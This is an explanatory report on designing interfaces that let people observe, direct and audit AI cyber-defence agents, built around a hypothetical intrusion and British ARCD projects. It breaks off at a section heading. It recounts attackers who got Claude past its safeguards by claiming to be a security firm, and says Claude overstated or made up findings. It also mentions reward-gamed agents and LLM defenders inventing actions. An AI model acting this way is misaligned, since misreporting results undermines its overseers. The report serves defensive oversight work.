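# Operator interfaces for human-machine teams in cyber defence: machine speed, observability and auditability

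## Why speed and oversight conflict in cyber defence

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team and tools that an organisation uses to watch its networks and respond to attacks. Most SOCs are small. The training institute SANS (2025) surveyed the field and put the baseline SOC at ten full-time staff, whose core work is sorting alerts, detecting threats and responding to incidents.

Part of this work is now passing to agents, which are programs that choose and carry out actions towards a goal. Some agents are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to improve a numerical score, and others run on a language model. Either kind can, in principle, cut an infected computer off from the network before a person has finished reading the alert. Machine speed is a pace of detection and action too fast for a person to approve each step.

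The organisation still answers for what the agent does. If an agent disconnects a hospital's booking system on a false alarm, somebody has to notice the mistake, reverse it and explain it. So the operator, the person who supervises, directs or works beside the agent (in a SOC, usually an analyst), needs an interface with screens that show the agent's activity, controls for changing or stopping it, and records to examine later. Designing this interface is hard because oversight takes time, and the organisation uses the agent to save time.

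### One intrusion, from alert to recovery

In a hypothetical attack, someone posing as the IT help desk phones a clerk in a company's finance department, persuades the clerk to reveal a password, and signs in as the clerk at 14:00. Attackers commonly get in by misusing a valid account. Together, this method, phishing, and the exploitation of public-facing applications and of remote services start 88% of incidents at large organisations, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*, an article on British government figures for the year to August 2026.

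A detection tool registers an unfamiliar device and raises an alert. The analyst sees a line in a queue with an account name, a time, the name of the rule that fired and a severity score. The analyst's first job is triage, or deciding which alerts deserve attention. Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* reported from a survey of 250 IT and security professionals that over a quarter of organisations receive more than 500 alerts a day. Two in five respondents had switched off a detection rule, or thought about it, because they could not keep up. Prophet Security, which commissioned the survey, published further results in *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (2026). The average organisation never investigates about 28% of its alerts, and the rest wait an average of 55 minutes (median 23) before an analyst picks them up.

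The analyst then investigates, pulling up the clerk's recent sign-ins, checking which programs are running on the laptop and which other machines it has contacted, and perhaps ringing the clerk. In the same survey, a thorough investigation takes about 75 minutes on average, with a median near 45.

If the analyst concludes that the intruder is real, the next step is containment, an action that stops an attack spreading, such as isolating a computer or disabling an account. The analyst can do this in a moment, but deciding to do it can take much longer because containment does damage of its own. Disabling the clerk's account stops one person working for an afternoon. Isolating the server that runs the payroll could leave the whole staff unpaid, so the analyst will probably want a manager's agreement first.

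Recovery is slower again. The team removes the attacker's tools, resets passwords, rebuilds machines from backups and brings services back one at a time. Some services were still offline a week after an AI-enabled attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions in late 2026, according to CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*. Finally, the team reviews what happened, what it missed and whether its own actions were sound. A faster agent would help mainly between the alert and containment, and would change little during recovery and review.

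### How the two clocks compare

Security companies measure attackers' speed in several ways. CrowdStrike (2026) uses "breakout time", the period between an intruder's first access and the move to a second computer. For criminal groups in 2025, it averaged 29 minutes, and the fastest case took 27 seconds. The company describes the average as a 65% increase in speed on 2024. Palo Alto Networks, which handled more than 750 major incidents between October 2024 and September 2025, measured how long intruders took to start removing data. The fastest 25% took 72 minutes, down from 285 a year earlier, according to KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026).

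If the alert fires the moment the intruder signs in, which is a generous assumption, an analyst working at the survey's average pace opens it at 14:55 and finishes investigating at 16:10. The intruder reaches a second computer at 14:29, before the analyst has opened the alert. If this is one of the fast intrusions, data starts leaving at 15:12, seventeen minutes into the investigation. A SOC working at the median times finishes at about 15:08, four minutes before the data starts leaving, but it still has to decide on containment.

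This arithmetic is rough because it combines averages from different populations, the survey's figures are self-reported, and every company quoted here sells a remedy for slow response. Analysts presumably also handle high-severity alerts first. But halving both human averages would still leave the investigation unfinished half an hour after the average breakout, so the conclusion does not depend on the exact figures.

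*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), from the incident-response firm Mandiant, reports that the median time between a first break-in and the hand-off to a second criminal group fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The hand-off is now this fast because the first group installs the second group's preferred malware during the initial infection, rather than negotiating a sale afterwards. A routine malware alert that an analyst could once safely leave for a few hours may now be the only warning of a ransomware attack, so it deserves higher priority.

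The same data also includes slow intrusions. Intruders in Mandiant's 2025 cases stayed a median of 14 days before discovery, up from 11, and a median of 122 days in espionage cases. When an intruder stays that long, an extra hour of human thought makes very little difference.

### Attacks run by AI

AI can make attackers faster. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented case, an operation that the company, which makes the Claude models, detected in mid-September 2025. A Chinese state-sponsored group used copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to attack roughly 30 organisations, and got into a handful of them. The attackers had told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. The AI did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work and, at its peak, carried out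 several operations a second.

The attackers had an oversight problem too, and they dealt with it by reserving human approval for a few points of escalation: moving from reconnaissance to exploitation, using stolen credentials to go further into a network, and choosing which data to take. In one typical sequence, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw and writing code to exploit it, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next phase. Claude also kept structured notes throughout, which let operators resume after a break or pass the work to someone else. Operators had to check Claude's findings because it frequently overstated them and sometimes made them up, for instance by reporting credentials that did not work.

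Defenders can adopt only part of this arrangement because their mistakes can do more harm than the few seconds an attacker loses by trying a useless password. If a defender's agent isolates the wrong server, it causes an outage, possibly a worse one than the intruder would have caused.

Later models need less help. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) on 1 December 2026, describes a test in a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models took control of the target systems in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's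 GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

The British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded with a warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Peter Haigh, its deputy chief technology officer, thought it possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest AI models could compromise some British enterprise networks unaided. He expected openly downloadable models to reach similar ability during 2027, and told organisations to treat risk analyses from 2025 or earlier as out of date. The advice included fixing vulnerabilities within hours and, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, being able to isolate compromised systems while keeping critical services running.

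For the question of speed, though, the most important detail of the test is that the network had no SOC. It ran automatic protection on its computers, but nobody was there to respond. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Haigh said the result was not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. Fifteen hours is also a long time compared with the previous section's figures. A team that took two hours over each alert would have had several chances to catch such an intruder, if the alerts fired and somebody opened them.

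### The vocabulary of oversight

Designers of these systems say a human is "in the loop" when a person must approve each action, so the agent proposes isolating the clerk's laptop and waits. A human is "on the loop" when the agent isolates the laptop at once while a person watches and can intervene. An agent's autonomy level is how much it may decide and do without a person's approval. This level can vary by action, so an agent might isolate laptops freely but need approval to isolate servers.

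Observability is the degree to which operators can see, while it matters, what the agent perceives, does and intends. Auditability is the degree to which others can later reconstruct and check the agent's actions and the reasons for them. An agent that displays a clear message for each action but saves no record is observable but not auditable. The reverse is true of an agent that writes ten thousand log lines a minute but has no display. Directability is the operator's ability to redirect, limit or stop the agent. Being on the loop requires both observability and directability, because a person who cannot see what the agent is doing, or cannot stop it, is supervising in name only.

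These ideas are older than their use in cyber defence. Supervisory control researchers had long studied people overseeing automatic machinery. In the 2000s and 2010s, a group around Gary Klein, Jeffrey Bradshaw and Matthew Johnson went further and asked what would make a machine a tolerable teammate. Johnson, working on robots, settled on observability, predictability and directability. Autonomy levels came separately, from scales for unmanned and self-driving vehicles.

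### The 2023 study of autonomous cyber defence

*Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Lohn, Knack and colleagues, June 2023) brought most of this vocabulary together for cyber defence. It was a joint study by the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute in Britain and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University in the United States. The study combined a literature review, experiments on existing agents and interviews with 23 experts from government, universities, defence research, companies and international law.

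The paper draws six requirements for a trustworthy system from its interviews. Three are observability, auditability and directability. The others concern the agent more than its operator: adaptability to new threats, security against theft or tampering, and transferability, meaning that the agent works in real networks that differ from the one it trained in. The list omits predictability, which the robotics researchers had wanted. The paper does not explain the omission, but it warns that agents trained by reinforcement learning may adopt tactics that people do not understand. Auditability partly compensates for this. The paper calls for the system to archive the agent's decisions and rationale, even when people cannot keep up with events, partly so that an organisation can show that its actions were lawful and proportionate.

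The requirements are the informed opinion of anonymous interviewees chosen for their experience, none of whom could have learned from using such a system in service at the time. The argument about speed does not depend on the interviews. An agent that waits for human approval at every step loses its speed advantage, so it must have some authority to act alone. Yet some of its actions are risky, such as stopping a service or permanently wiping someone's computer, and even human defenders rarely have full freedom to take them. Agents can also pursue a goal too literally. For example, an agent told only to keep malware off every system could succeed by turning every system off.

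Lohn and colleagues propose a sliding scale, with one figure relating the level of autonomy to the complexity of the action and the impact of an error. On this reasoning, an agent might block a single suspicious web address without approval, while a person would have to approve a complicated change to a factory's control network. The choice is harder when the two measures suggest different levels of autonomy. Disabling the chief administrator's account, for example, is simple, but a mistake could lock the defenders out of their own network in the middle of an attack. In such cases, the impact of an error seems to be the better guide.

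Neither measure captures the harm caused by waiting. The paper discusses that separately and suggests that permitted autonomy could rise and fall with the threat, much as the American military's readiness for war does under the DEFCON scale. It leaves open how to set the thresholds, and in particular how often an agent should stop and ask, given that each question joins a queue of other work. According to the paper, companies were making such decisions for themselves in 2023, and commercial secrecy made the results hard to judge.

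They also note that not everything in an attack happens at machine speed. Copying large files takes time even for a sophisticated attacker, and an automated attacker may go slowly on purpose to avoid detection. Defenders can also slow their own network, or switch it to manual operation, so that people can keep up. Some tasks can therefore stay entirely with people, and in others a person can steer the agent during the engagement. Mandiant's 122-day espionage cases and the 15-hour median in AISI's test support this. However, an intruder who has spent four months mapping a network may need only minutes to wreck it, and the operator will not know in advance when that will happen.

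### What has changed since 2023

Lohn and colleagues found no autonomous cyber defence system in operational use and expected practical use to be years away. The agents they examined ran in simulators. In one well-known competition, the simulated network had thirteen computers, and the winning entry considered 36 of the 158 possible defensive actions.

AI has since become common in SOCs. A SANS survey found that 79% of SOCs use AI tools, but only 36% have built them into a defined workflow (Elastic, *2026 SANS SOC Survey*, 2026). These figures don't measure autonomy, because a SOC counts towards the 79% whether its analysts ask a chatbot to summarise alerts or it runs an agent that isolates servers without being asked.

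*Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, by Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues at the US Army's Cyber Institute (2026), reports that modern operations now use agents in both attack and defence. Defensive agents, most of which are still trained with reinforcement learning, are good at quick tactical choices such as picking a containment action or changing a firewall rule. They do badly when a decision depends on context, or when the network is unlike the ones they trained on. This is difficult for the operator, who has no time to check the quick decisions the agent makes best but would know the kind of context it misses, for example that odd traffic from the payroll server is only the month-end run.

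Dotterrer and colleagues use the term "control deficit" for the overall gap between what agents can do and what people can responsibly control. They think it hurts defenders more than attackers, because one person with little equipment can deploy an attacking agent, while a defensive agent needs integration, validation and the cooperation of a whole organisation. The pressure to deploy is still growing, and the NCSC has proposed a "Cyber Shield" in which agents would find weaknesses and defend against threats in real time. Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout called the idea a logical step but warned in Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments* that in critical settings the wrong defensive action can be as disruptive as the attack.

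### Two demands on one interface

In the finance clerk example, a company agent with authority to contain threats might disable the clerk's account and isolate the laptop at 14:01. The analyst on duty would have perhaps half a minute to spare for this. In that time, the screen has to show what the agent did, its main reason, what it will do next and how to stop or undo these actions. A full account of the evidence would be counterproductive at this point, because the analyst would either skip it or fall behind while reading.

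The next morning, the same analyst needs a full record of the observations the agent relied on, the alternatives open to it, the order of events and the rule that permitted its action. Some questions will come much later. Kutscher describes intruders who went unnoticed for nearly 400 days in organisations that kept their logs for 90, so nobody could establish how they had got in. An organisation that also deleted its records of an agent's decisions after 90 days would be unable to use them to investigate an intrusion discovered that late.

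The brief view and the full record have to agree, which in practice means generating the brief view from the full record. In quiet hours, the operator can prepare for busy ones by reviewing the agent's past decisions, finding the ones that were wrong, and changing which actions the agent may take without asking when someone next signs in as the clerk.

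## A British military console for supervising cyber defence agents

The Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence programme (ARCD), a British military research programme, has built a prototype of such an interface. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's research agency, funded the programme, which ran until March 2025. The consultancy Frazer-Nash managed the development of the agents, and the defence company QinetiQ tested them. Development alone involved over 100 contracts and cost more than £20 million, according to Frazer-Nash's *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter* (2025).

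The programme was justified partly by a shortage of cyber specialists and partly by the speed of attacks. *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence* (Miles, Farmer and colleagues, 2024) explains that a drone or a convoy of lorries carries computers but rarely a cyber specialist, and that skilled defenders are too scarce to post to every system. In *Can We Trust Autonomous Cyber Defence for Military Systems?*, Revell (2023) expected machine-speed attacks to outrun human defenders in 10 to 15 years. That estimate now looks too long, because two years later Anthropic caught attackers whose AI carried out several operations a second. The programme aspired to "full auto" cyber defence, in which agents respond and recover unaided.

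In August 2024, Miles and colleagues reported that most of the research on the agents had taken place in simulators. Their trained agents had successfully defended networks of up to about twenty machines, with one early result on fifty, while real networks can have thousands. A later project put agents onto Dstl's stand-in for a Royal Navy ship's control system. Frazer-Nash believes this was a world first for military equipment of this kind.

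### The Tulpa console

Tulpa, a firm that works on human-machine teaming, built the console. Frazer-Nash says ARCD needed the project to learn how agents should work beside operators of varying skill and how to move from current practice to full automation. The console lets users manage agents at different autonomy levels in simulated attacks. Tulpa interviewed more than ten military stakeholders about their requirements, then worked with military users to test a five-stage workflow: configuration and policy, performance monitoring, correction during operation, wind-down, and after-action review. Frazer-Nash lists these stages but does not describe the screens, though other ARCD projects give a good idea of what an operator would have to deal with.

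Before any attack, the operator decides what the agent may do alone and how to balance security against keeping systems available. Restoring a machine from a backup, for example, removes an intruder but takes the machine out of service in the meantime. A ship's captain might accept an hour's outage in port but refuse it at sea. Roke, another contractor, trained agents both to keep attackers out and to keep legitimate users working. This produced a set of policies, each of which could improve on one objective only by giving up some of the other, so somebody has to choose among them. Roke then began work on software that would choose a policy based on the mission's priorities. The operator would set those priorities, and the console would need to show which policy the software had chosen.

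Displaying an agent's reward, the score it learned to maximise, can mislead an operator who is monitoring its performance. Decision Lab built a tool that picks out agents whose average reward rises during training even though they are not learning to complete their task. BAE Systems trained new attackers against the winner of CAGE Challenge 2, a public competition for defensive agents, and found the winner highly exploitable. An operator would probably learn more from outcomes, such as how many machines are infected and which services are still running.

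Correction during operation matters because agents that perform well on average can still choose bad actions. In a separate project, Tulpa set a team of language models to defend a simulated network, with different models handling detection, prediction, criticism and action. The team scored −125.4 on average, against −273 for a leading reinforcement-learning method (closer to zero is better). But the models often chose unpredictable or inappropriate actions, and sometimes apparently made up actions that did not exist. An operator has to be able to stop one such action without losing the agent's help with everything else. It is less clear what correction would involve. BAE assumed that in many real settings a defensive agent cannot learn once deployed. If so, the operator can overrule the agent or tighten its limits, but the agent will repeat the mistake at the next opportunity until somebody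 retrains it.

Wind-down is easy to overlook. If the agent disables the finance clerk's account at 14:01 and the analyst switches the agent off at 18:00, the account stays disabled and the laptop stays isolated, but nothing is tracking either change. Before the agent stops, the console should list every change still in force and assign each one an owner. After-action review then examines whether those changes were justified.

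Full auto would remove only monitoring and correction from this workflow. People would still have to set the policy, take back control and review what happened, so the console would remain useful even if the programme achieved its most ambitious goal.

There are no published results from the console's users. The final newsletter listed the project as ongoing. Frazer-Nash's *Realising the potential of autonomous cyber defence* (May 2025) reported that military users had evaluated the teaming prototypes to explore how different autonomy modes could build trust and encourage adoption. It gave no figures and did not say which mode the users preferred or whether they caught the agents' mistakes. QinetiQ's *Rising cyber threats and workforce gaps* (2025), published a month after the programme ended, still listed teaming between agents and operators among the areas that needed further work before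 deployment.

An MIT thesis, *Policy and Technical Recommendations for Integrating...*, offers a partial comparison. It presents three proof-of-concept interfaces for one autonomous cyber system, with the human in, on and out of the loop. The interfaces show that one system can support several autonomy levels, but not whether operators supervise it any better as a result.

### Three ways to show an agent's reasons

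After-action reviewers need to know why an agent acted, but an agent trained by reinforcement learning stores what it has learned as a large set of numbers in a neural network, which people cannot read as reasons. The consultancy BMT and the AI firm Mind Foundry built a demonstrator that tried to explain the actions of several cooperating agents to incident responders. Frazer-Nash's *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter* (2023) reports that the team broke each explanation into what happened, when, where, why and how. The project grew well beyond its original scope because the team found that it could not convey the "why" without the other four.

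The demonstrator draws the network as a diagram and offers two views. A step-by-step view follows the agents' decisions one at a time, and a post-mortem view covers the whole incident after it ends. Revell reports that the two views need different designs, and the clerk's case suggests why. An analyst would lose time searching a complete timeline for the latest decision. The next morning, a reviewer clicking through dozens of single steps would probably miss patterns, such as an early warning that the agent passed over.

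Revell names three methods that can explain why an agent acted. The simplest is scenario replay, in which the user rewinds the incident and watches it again. In the clerk's case, the reviewer sees the laptop contact the payroll server for the first time at 14:01:00 and the agent isolate the laptop three seconds later. This order suggests that the agent reacted to the contact, but does not prove it, because the agent may have reacted to something else in those three seconds.

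Shapley values go further by estimating how much each fact contributed to a decision. The idea comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings fairly among its members. Suppose the agent gives each possible action a score between 0 and 1, and isolates a laptop when the score for doing so reaches 0.50. It already knows that an unfamiliar device has signed in as the clerk. Two further facts may affect the score:

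| What else the agent knows | Score for isolating the laptop |
|---|---|
| Neither fact | 0.30 |
| The laptop has contacted the payroll server for the first time | 0.80 |
| The clerk is doing month-end payroll work | 0.20 |
| Both facts | 0.60 |

A fact's contribution depends on when the agent learns it. If the agent learns of the first contact before the payroll work, the score rises by 0.50 (from 0.30 to 0.80). If it learns of the contact second, the score rises by 0.40 (from 0.20 to 0.60). The contact's Shapley value is the average, +0.45. The same calculation for the payroll work gives −0.10 and −0.20, which average to −0.15. The two values add up to +0.30, the difference between the score with both facts and the score with neither. In general, if v(S) is the score when the agent knows the set of facts S, the Shapley value of fact i is the average of v(S with i added) − v(S) over every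 order in which the agent could learn the facts, where S is the set learned before i. Twenty facts make over a million possible sets, so tools such as SHAP, which the demonstrator uses, usually estimate the values.

The method explains only one decision at a time. Another ARCD team, from Frazer-Nash and Howard Science, pointed out that tools of this type do not show how facts combine or why an agent's behaviour suddenly changes. That team tried to do better with genetic algorithms, but its method worked only in simple cases and did not suit problems with several valid answers, which are common in cyber defence.

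Reward decomposition, the third method, splits the agent's expected score into the goals behind it. Miles and colleagues describe a reward scheme from ARCD's convoy project that could illustrate this. A lorry earns 5 points for arriving on time with its cargo, 4 for arriving late with it, 2 for arriving without it, and nothing if it never arrives. Suppose malware has reached one lorry. The agent can restart the lorry's computer, which makes the lorry late but saves the cargo, or carry on with an even chance of losing the cargo. Restarting earns 4 points and carrying on earns 3.5 on average, so the agent restarts. The decomposition would show that restarting gives up 1 point for punctuality to avoid an expected loss of 1.5 points for cargo. An officer with no training in machine learning can follow this reasoning and disagree with it, perhaps because punctuality matters more today than the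 designers assumed.

Most cyber defence agents have more complicated rewards. *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) says that designers typically combine many penalties and incentives, which may bias agents towards riskier solutions. Decomposing the reward could show that one penalty dominates the others, but an explanation with twenty terms would be no use in an emergency. Decomposition also cannot reveal a consideration that the designers left out. For example, the convoy agent gets no points for concealing the convoy's position, so concealment would never appear in its explanations.

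### How users reacted to the explanations

Unlike the console, the BMT demonstrator has some published user findings, although Frazer-Nash summarises them in a paragraph and doesn't give the number of participants. Participants could use the contextual information to work out why an agent had acted, but they found negative SHAP scores difficult to interpret and wanted a higher-level explanation. A score of −0.15 for the payroll work means that the agent counted it as a reason against isolating the laptop, but a user could easily think the agent had doubted or ignored it. The same fact might count in favour of another action, such as asking the analyst.

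Participants also responded better when the facts in the explanation matched what they thought mattered, so they needed the explanation most when they disagreed with the agent. Asking people whether they like such a tool is a poor way to judge it, because an explanation that confirms what the user already thinks will score well even if the user and the agent are both wrong. The team concluded that explanations must suit the user's role, relate to the mission and arrive in time.

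A project by Cambridge Consultants came closer to the higher-level explanation that these users wanted. The firm added a second neural network that classifies the agent's behaviour and describes it in a sentence. In the firm's example, the agent changes one machine's access rules, and the explanation is a suspected denial-of-service attack (an attempt to overwhelm a system with traffic), based on very high traffic on a particular link. The firm found that it could make explanation a training target without losing performance. However, because a separate network produces the explanation, it could be wrong even when the agent's action is right.

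As Revell warned, an evaluation must separate the quality of an explanation from the quality of the agent's performance. For example, Decision Lab built a model for the programme to spot malicious insiders, using synthetic records of 2,000 employees over 17 months. The interface was clear and users could question the model about individual cases, so they might well have rated it highly in a satisfaction survey. But the model was poor at identifying malicious behaviour, partly because malicious and innocent employees behaved in similar ways.

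Developers may benefit from explanations more readily than operators do. BMT found them invaluable for debugging, and *Unveiling the Black Box* (2025) argues for explaining agents during training. An agent can settle on a narrow tactic long before the problem shows in its overall scores, and developers can still intervene at that stage.

### VIRA, an agent for operators without cyber training

All of these explanations are meant for users who understand networks, whereas VIRA, the Virtual Incident Response Agent (originally "Analyst"), is for people who may not. The company Exalens developed it to give "cyber first aid" to equipment in the field. VIRA analyses alerts, then either triggers a containment action or recommends one to a non-expert operator, as a stopgap until specialists can make a full repair. The original contract was worth £277,128, according to Contracts Finder's *Schedule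 of Requirements for Contract No: PA0000000408*.

Miles and colleagues describe a trial with a real three-stage attack on a physical test network of sensors, servers, laptops and a small robot. When the attackers installed a hidden channel for sending commands, VIRA blocked that type of traffic to the channel's destination. When they scanned the network, it imposed a broader block. When they tried to guess a password by brute force, it went back to the narrow block. The project team judged all three responses suitable and comparable to a human defender's, which is encouraging, but the trial covered only three decisions and the team was assessing its own project.

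At the first and third stages of the trial, VIRA dismissed the alert and then imposed the block. An operator who glanced at the screen between the two actions would have seen that the agent had dismissed a genuine attack, and might reasonably have switched it off. A live screen should show such a sequence as a single response.

If the system recommends an action instead of triggering it, the person who approves it may not be a cyber expert. A drone pilot, for example, cannot judge whether traffic on a given port is hostile, but does know whether the drone can do without its video link for ten minutes. So a recommendation should describe the effect on the mission for the operator to approve, and the technical name of the action should go in the record.

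In its second phase, VIRA was meant to become the first ARCD agent to work under "rules of engagement", which would adjust the actions it may select, as an NCSC briefing paper had recommended. Frazer-Nash does not give the rules, but one might forbid the agent to cut a drone's control link in flight while allowing it on the ground. Such a rule would prevent a non-expert from approving a disastrous recommendation, because the agent would never make it. The project team installed VIRA on a Dstl drone, and initial field trials showed that the integration worked. When Frazer-Nash described the project, the final demonstration, due in January 2025, had not yet taken place.

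### MITRE's guide as a yardstick

ARCD published no design standard for its interfaces, but a suitable one already existed. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, had surveyed the research on human-machine teaming because developers rarely used the findings in operational systems. The resulting *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018) groups general requirements under ten themes. Designers adapt these requirements to their own system by interviewing users and analysing the interviews.

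The outline of the Tulpa console does well on one of these themes, directability, which in the guide includes switching between autonomy levels and taking manual control. Its handling of calibrated trust is more doubtful. McDermott and colleagues want users to know when they can rely on the automation and when to watch it more closely, so a good interface will sometimes reduce trust. An evaluation that aims to build trust and encourage adoption could miss this. The guide also sets a bare minimum of three to five interviews per role, so Tulpa's ten or so interviews would just about cover three roles, perhaps analysts, commanders and crew without cyber training.

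Three of the themes largely determine what goes on a screen. Observability requires showing users how reliable the system is, what it is doing, what it intends to do, and the information behind its recommendations. Directing attention means alerting users to changes and their implications, and anticipating events where possible. Information presentation means combining information coherently and reducing mental effort. The guide deliberately leaves the details to the designer, and the clerk's incident is a convenient case for working them out.

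### A live screen for the clerk's incident

The policy here allows the agent to disable user accounts and isolate laptops, but requires it to ask before isolating a server. At 14:01:05, the agent has already dealt with the clerk's account and laptop, and is asking about the payroll server. The analyst has about half a minute. Most adults read around 240 words a minute, so the screen could hold at most 120 words, and it should hold far fewer because the analyst also has to decide something. This version has about sixty:

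| Part of the screen | What the analyst reads | MITRE theme |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Isolate the payroll server? This would stop tonight's pay run. No answer by 14:03: the server stays connected. | Directing attention |
| Done | Disabled the clerk's account. Isolated the clerk's laptop. | Observability (activity) |
| Why | An unknown device used the clerk's password. The laptop then contacted the payroll server for the first time. | Observability (sources) |
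| Next | Watching other finance accounts for the same device. | Observability (intentions) |
| Doubt | No data from the payroll server since 13:58. | Observability (reliability) |
| Controls | Restore account. Reconnect laptop. Pause agent. | Directability |

The decision comes first because it is the only item with a deadline, and only the decision should make a sound. If every completed action also set off an alarm, the agent would lengthen the alert queue it is meant to shorten. The question includes its main implication, the pay run, because an analyst may not know what the server is doing that evening. It also states what will happen if nobody answers. The organisation has to choose that default during configuration, when there is time to discuss it.

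The screen merges alerts from several tools into one incident, and it should merge the actions of several agents in the same way. In ARCD's work on ship systems, two agents took on separate roles without instruction, one containing infections and the other removing them. An analyst with half a minute needs to know what has happened to the laptop, and can find out later which agent did it. The network diagram should probably shrink too. A diagram of twenty machines fits on a screen, but one of two thousand would be unreadable, so the live view might show only the clerk's laptop, the payroll server and their neighbours.

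The analyst sees the strongest reason as a sentence, with no Shapley values, and can open the other reasons if there is time. Predictions deserve similar restraint. BAE trained a model to anticipate an attacking agent's moves, and Revell reports that in early results the targeted user was easier to predict than the exact machine, though the model usually identified the right branch of the network. On that evidence, the display could fairly warn "probably heading for the finance servers", but a red circle around one server would suggest more certainty than those results support. Later versions were significantly more accurate, so a designer should test this again with the current model.

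### A review screen for the same incident

The next morning, the reviewer has an hour and different questions. The main panel is a timeline, which the reviewer can replay from any point:

| Time | New information | What followed | Rule in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00:00 | An unknown device signs in as the clerk | Agent scores isolation of the laptop at 0.20 and keeps watching | Laptops: act at 0.50 |
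| 14:01:00 | The laptop contacts the payroll server for the first time | The score rises to 0.60 | Laptops: act at 0.50 |
| 14:01:02 | None | Agent disables the account | Accounts: act, then report |
| 14:01:03 | None | Agent isolates the laptop | Laptops: act at 0.50 |
| 14:01:04 | Agent finds no data from the payroll server since 13:58 | Agent asks to isolate the server | Servers: ask first |
| 14:01:31 | None | Analyst refuses because of the pay run | Analyst's decision |

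Laying the incident out like this reveals an oddity the analyst had no time to notice, which is that the payroll server stopped sending data two minutes before the intruder signed in. Somebody may have restarted the monitoring software, or the intruder may have already been inside by another route. If the intruder was already inside, the analyst made the wrong decision for an understandable reason, and the team has another machine to examine this morning.

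Selecting a row opens the details. For the isolation of the laptop, these would include the two Shapley values, each explained in a sentence beside it: the first contact counted strongly in favour (+0.45), and the month-end work counted slightly against (−0.15). The details would also include alternatives, such as blocking only the connection to the payroll server, with the expected effect of each on security and on the clerk's work. For the refusal, the reviewer needs an exact copy of the live screen at 14:01:31. Without it, the reviewer could easily blame the analyst for missing something that was never on the screen. To further reduce the risk of unfair blame, the review screen could hide the outcome of the incident until the reviewer has recorded a first opinion.

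Following Revell's warning, the reviewer uses the form at the end to judge the action and the explanation separately. They can test the explanation by deleting the first contact from the agent's inputs and rerunning the decision, if the log has kept those inputs and the exact version of the agent. In this case, the score falls to 0.20 and the agent does not isolate the laptop, so the decision did depend on the stated reason. If the agent had still isolated the laptop, the action might have been right, but the explanation on the analyst's screen would have been false.

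Detailed explanations might help an attacker who obtained them, for instance to reconstruct the agent's training data. The firm Intellium AI tested this for ARCD and found that SHAP values did not help attackers in this way, though Frazer-Nash cautions that the result may not extend to other methods. The review screen still shows the exact score at which the agent acts, so access to it should be at least as restricted as access to the agent's controls.

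## Experiments on how much an agent should decide and explain

ARCD's contractors built displays that could help an operator supervise an agent, but published little on whether they do. Other researchers have tested parts of that question in small experiments, several of which measure what people think of an agent more thoroughly than how well they work with it.

### A randomised trial at a NATO exercise

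The most realistic trial took place at Cyber Coalition, NATO's largest annual cyber defence exercise, which involved more than 1,000 defenders in Tallinn and elsewhere (NATO Allied Command Transformation, *Exercise Cyber Coalition 2022 Concludes in Estonia*, 2022). *Evaluation of an autonomous intelligent cyberdefense agent at NATO cyber coalition exercise* (Blakely, Billings and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment there with six teams. The researchers gave three randomly chosen teams a prototype of the Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA), which a NATO research group had designed for military networks.

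According to Argonne National Laboratory, the US government laboratory that built the prototype, each team set up computer services and a small power grid at an imaginary military base, then tried to keep them running. If the power failed for more than ten minutes, critical systems could go offline. The six teams did not know the scenario or the networks in advance, and they attacked one another while defending themselves.

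The prototype collected data about the network and advised its users on what to do next. Users could see its "knowledge graph", a map of how attack patterns, network traffic and target systems are related. In the clerk's case, such a graph might link the unfamiliar device to the clerk's account, the account to the laptop, and the laptop to the payroll server. The graph makes what the agent perceives observable, so a user could spot a missing server, but would need a separate display to learn what the agent intended to do about the servers it did include.

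Blakely and colleagues measured the teams' own reports and the total time their systems stayed up. All six teams kept their grids online, so the prototype could not show an advantage on that outcome. Total uptime could still have differed between teams, but six teams can't establish much. Six teams can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways, so if the prototype made no difference, the three teams that had it would take the top three places in one trial out of 20. That is the most favourable ranking possible. If they came first, second and fourth, the probability of doing at least that well by chance would be one in ten.

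Random assignment does little to balance groups this small. The two most skilled teams had a 40% chance of being assigned to the same group. The teams' results also depended on each other, because an agent that gave its users more time to attack would lower every other team's uptime and so look better than it was.

Argonne states that the prototype helped its teams understand the attacks and the attackers. That may be true, but Argonne built the software and led the experiment. The trial was probably more useful for finding faults. Blakely and colleagues concluded that the automated responses and the interaction with operators both needed further work, which is a reasonable conclusion from a trial with three teams.

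### Setting autonomy by phase of work

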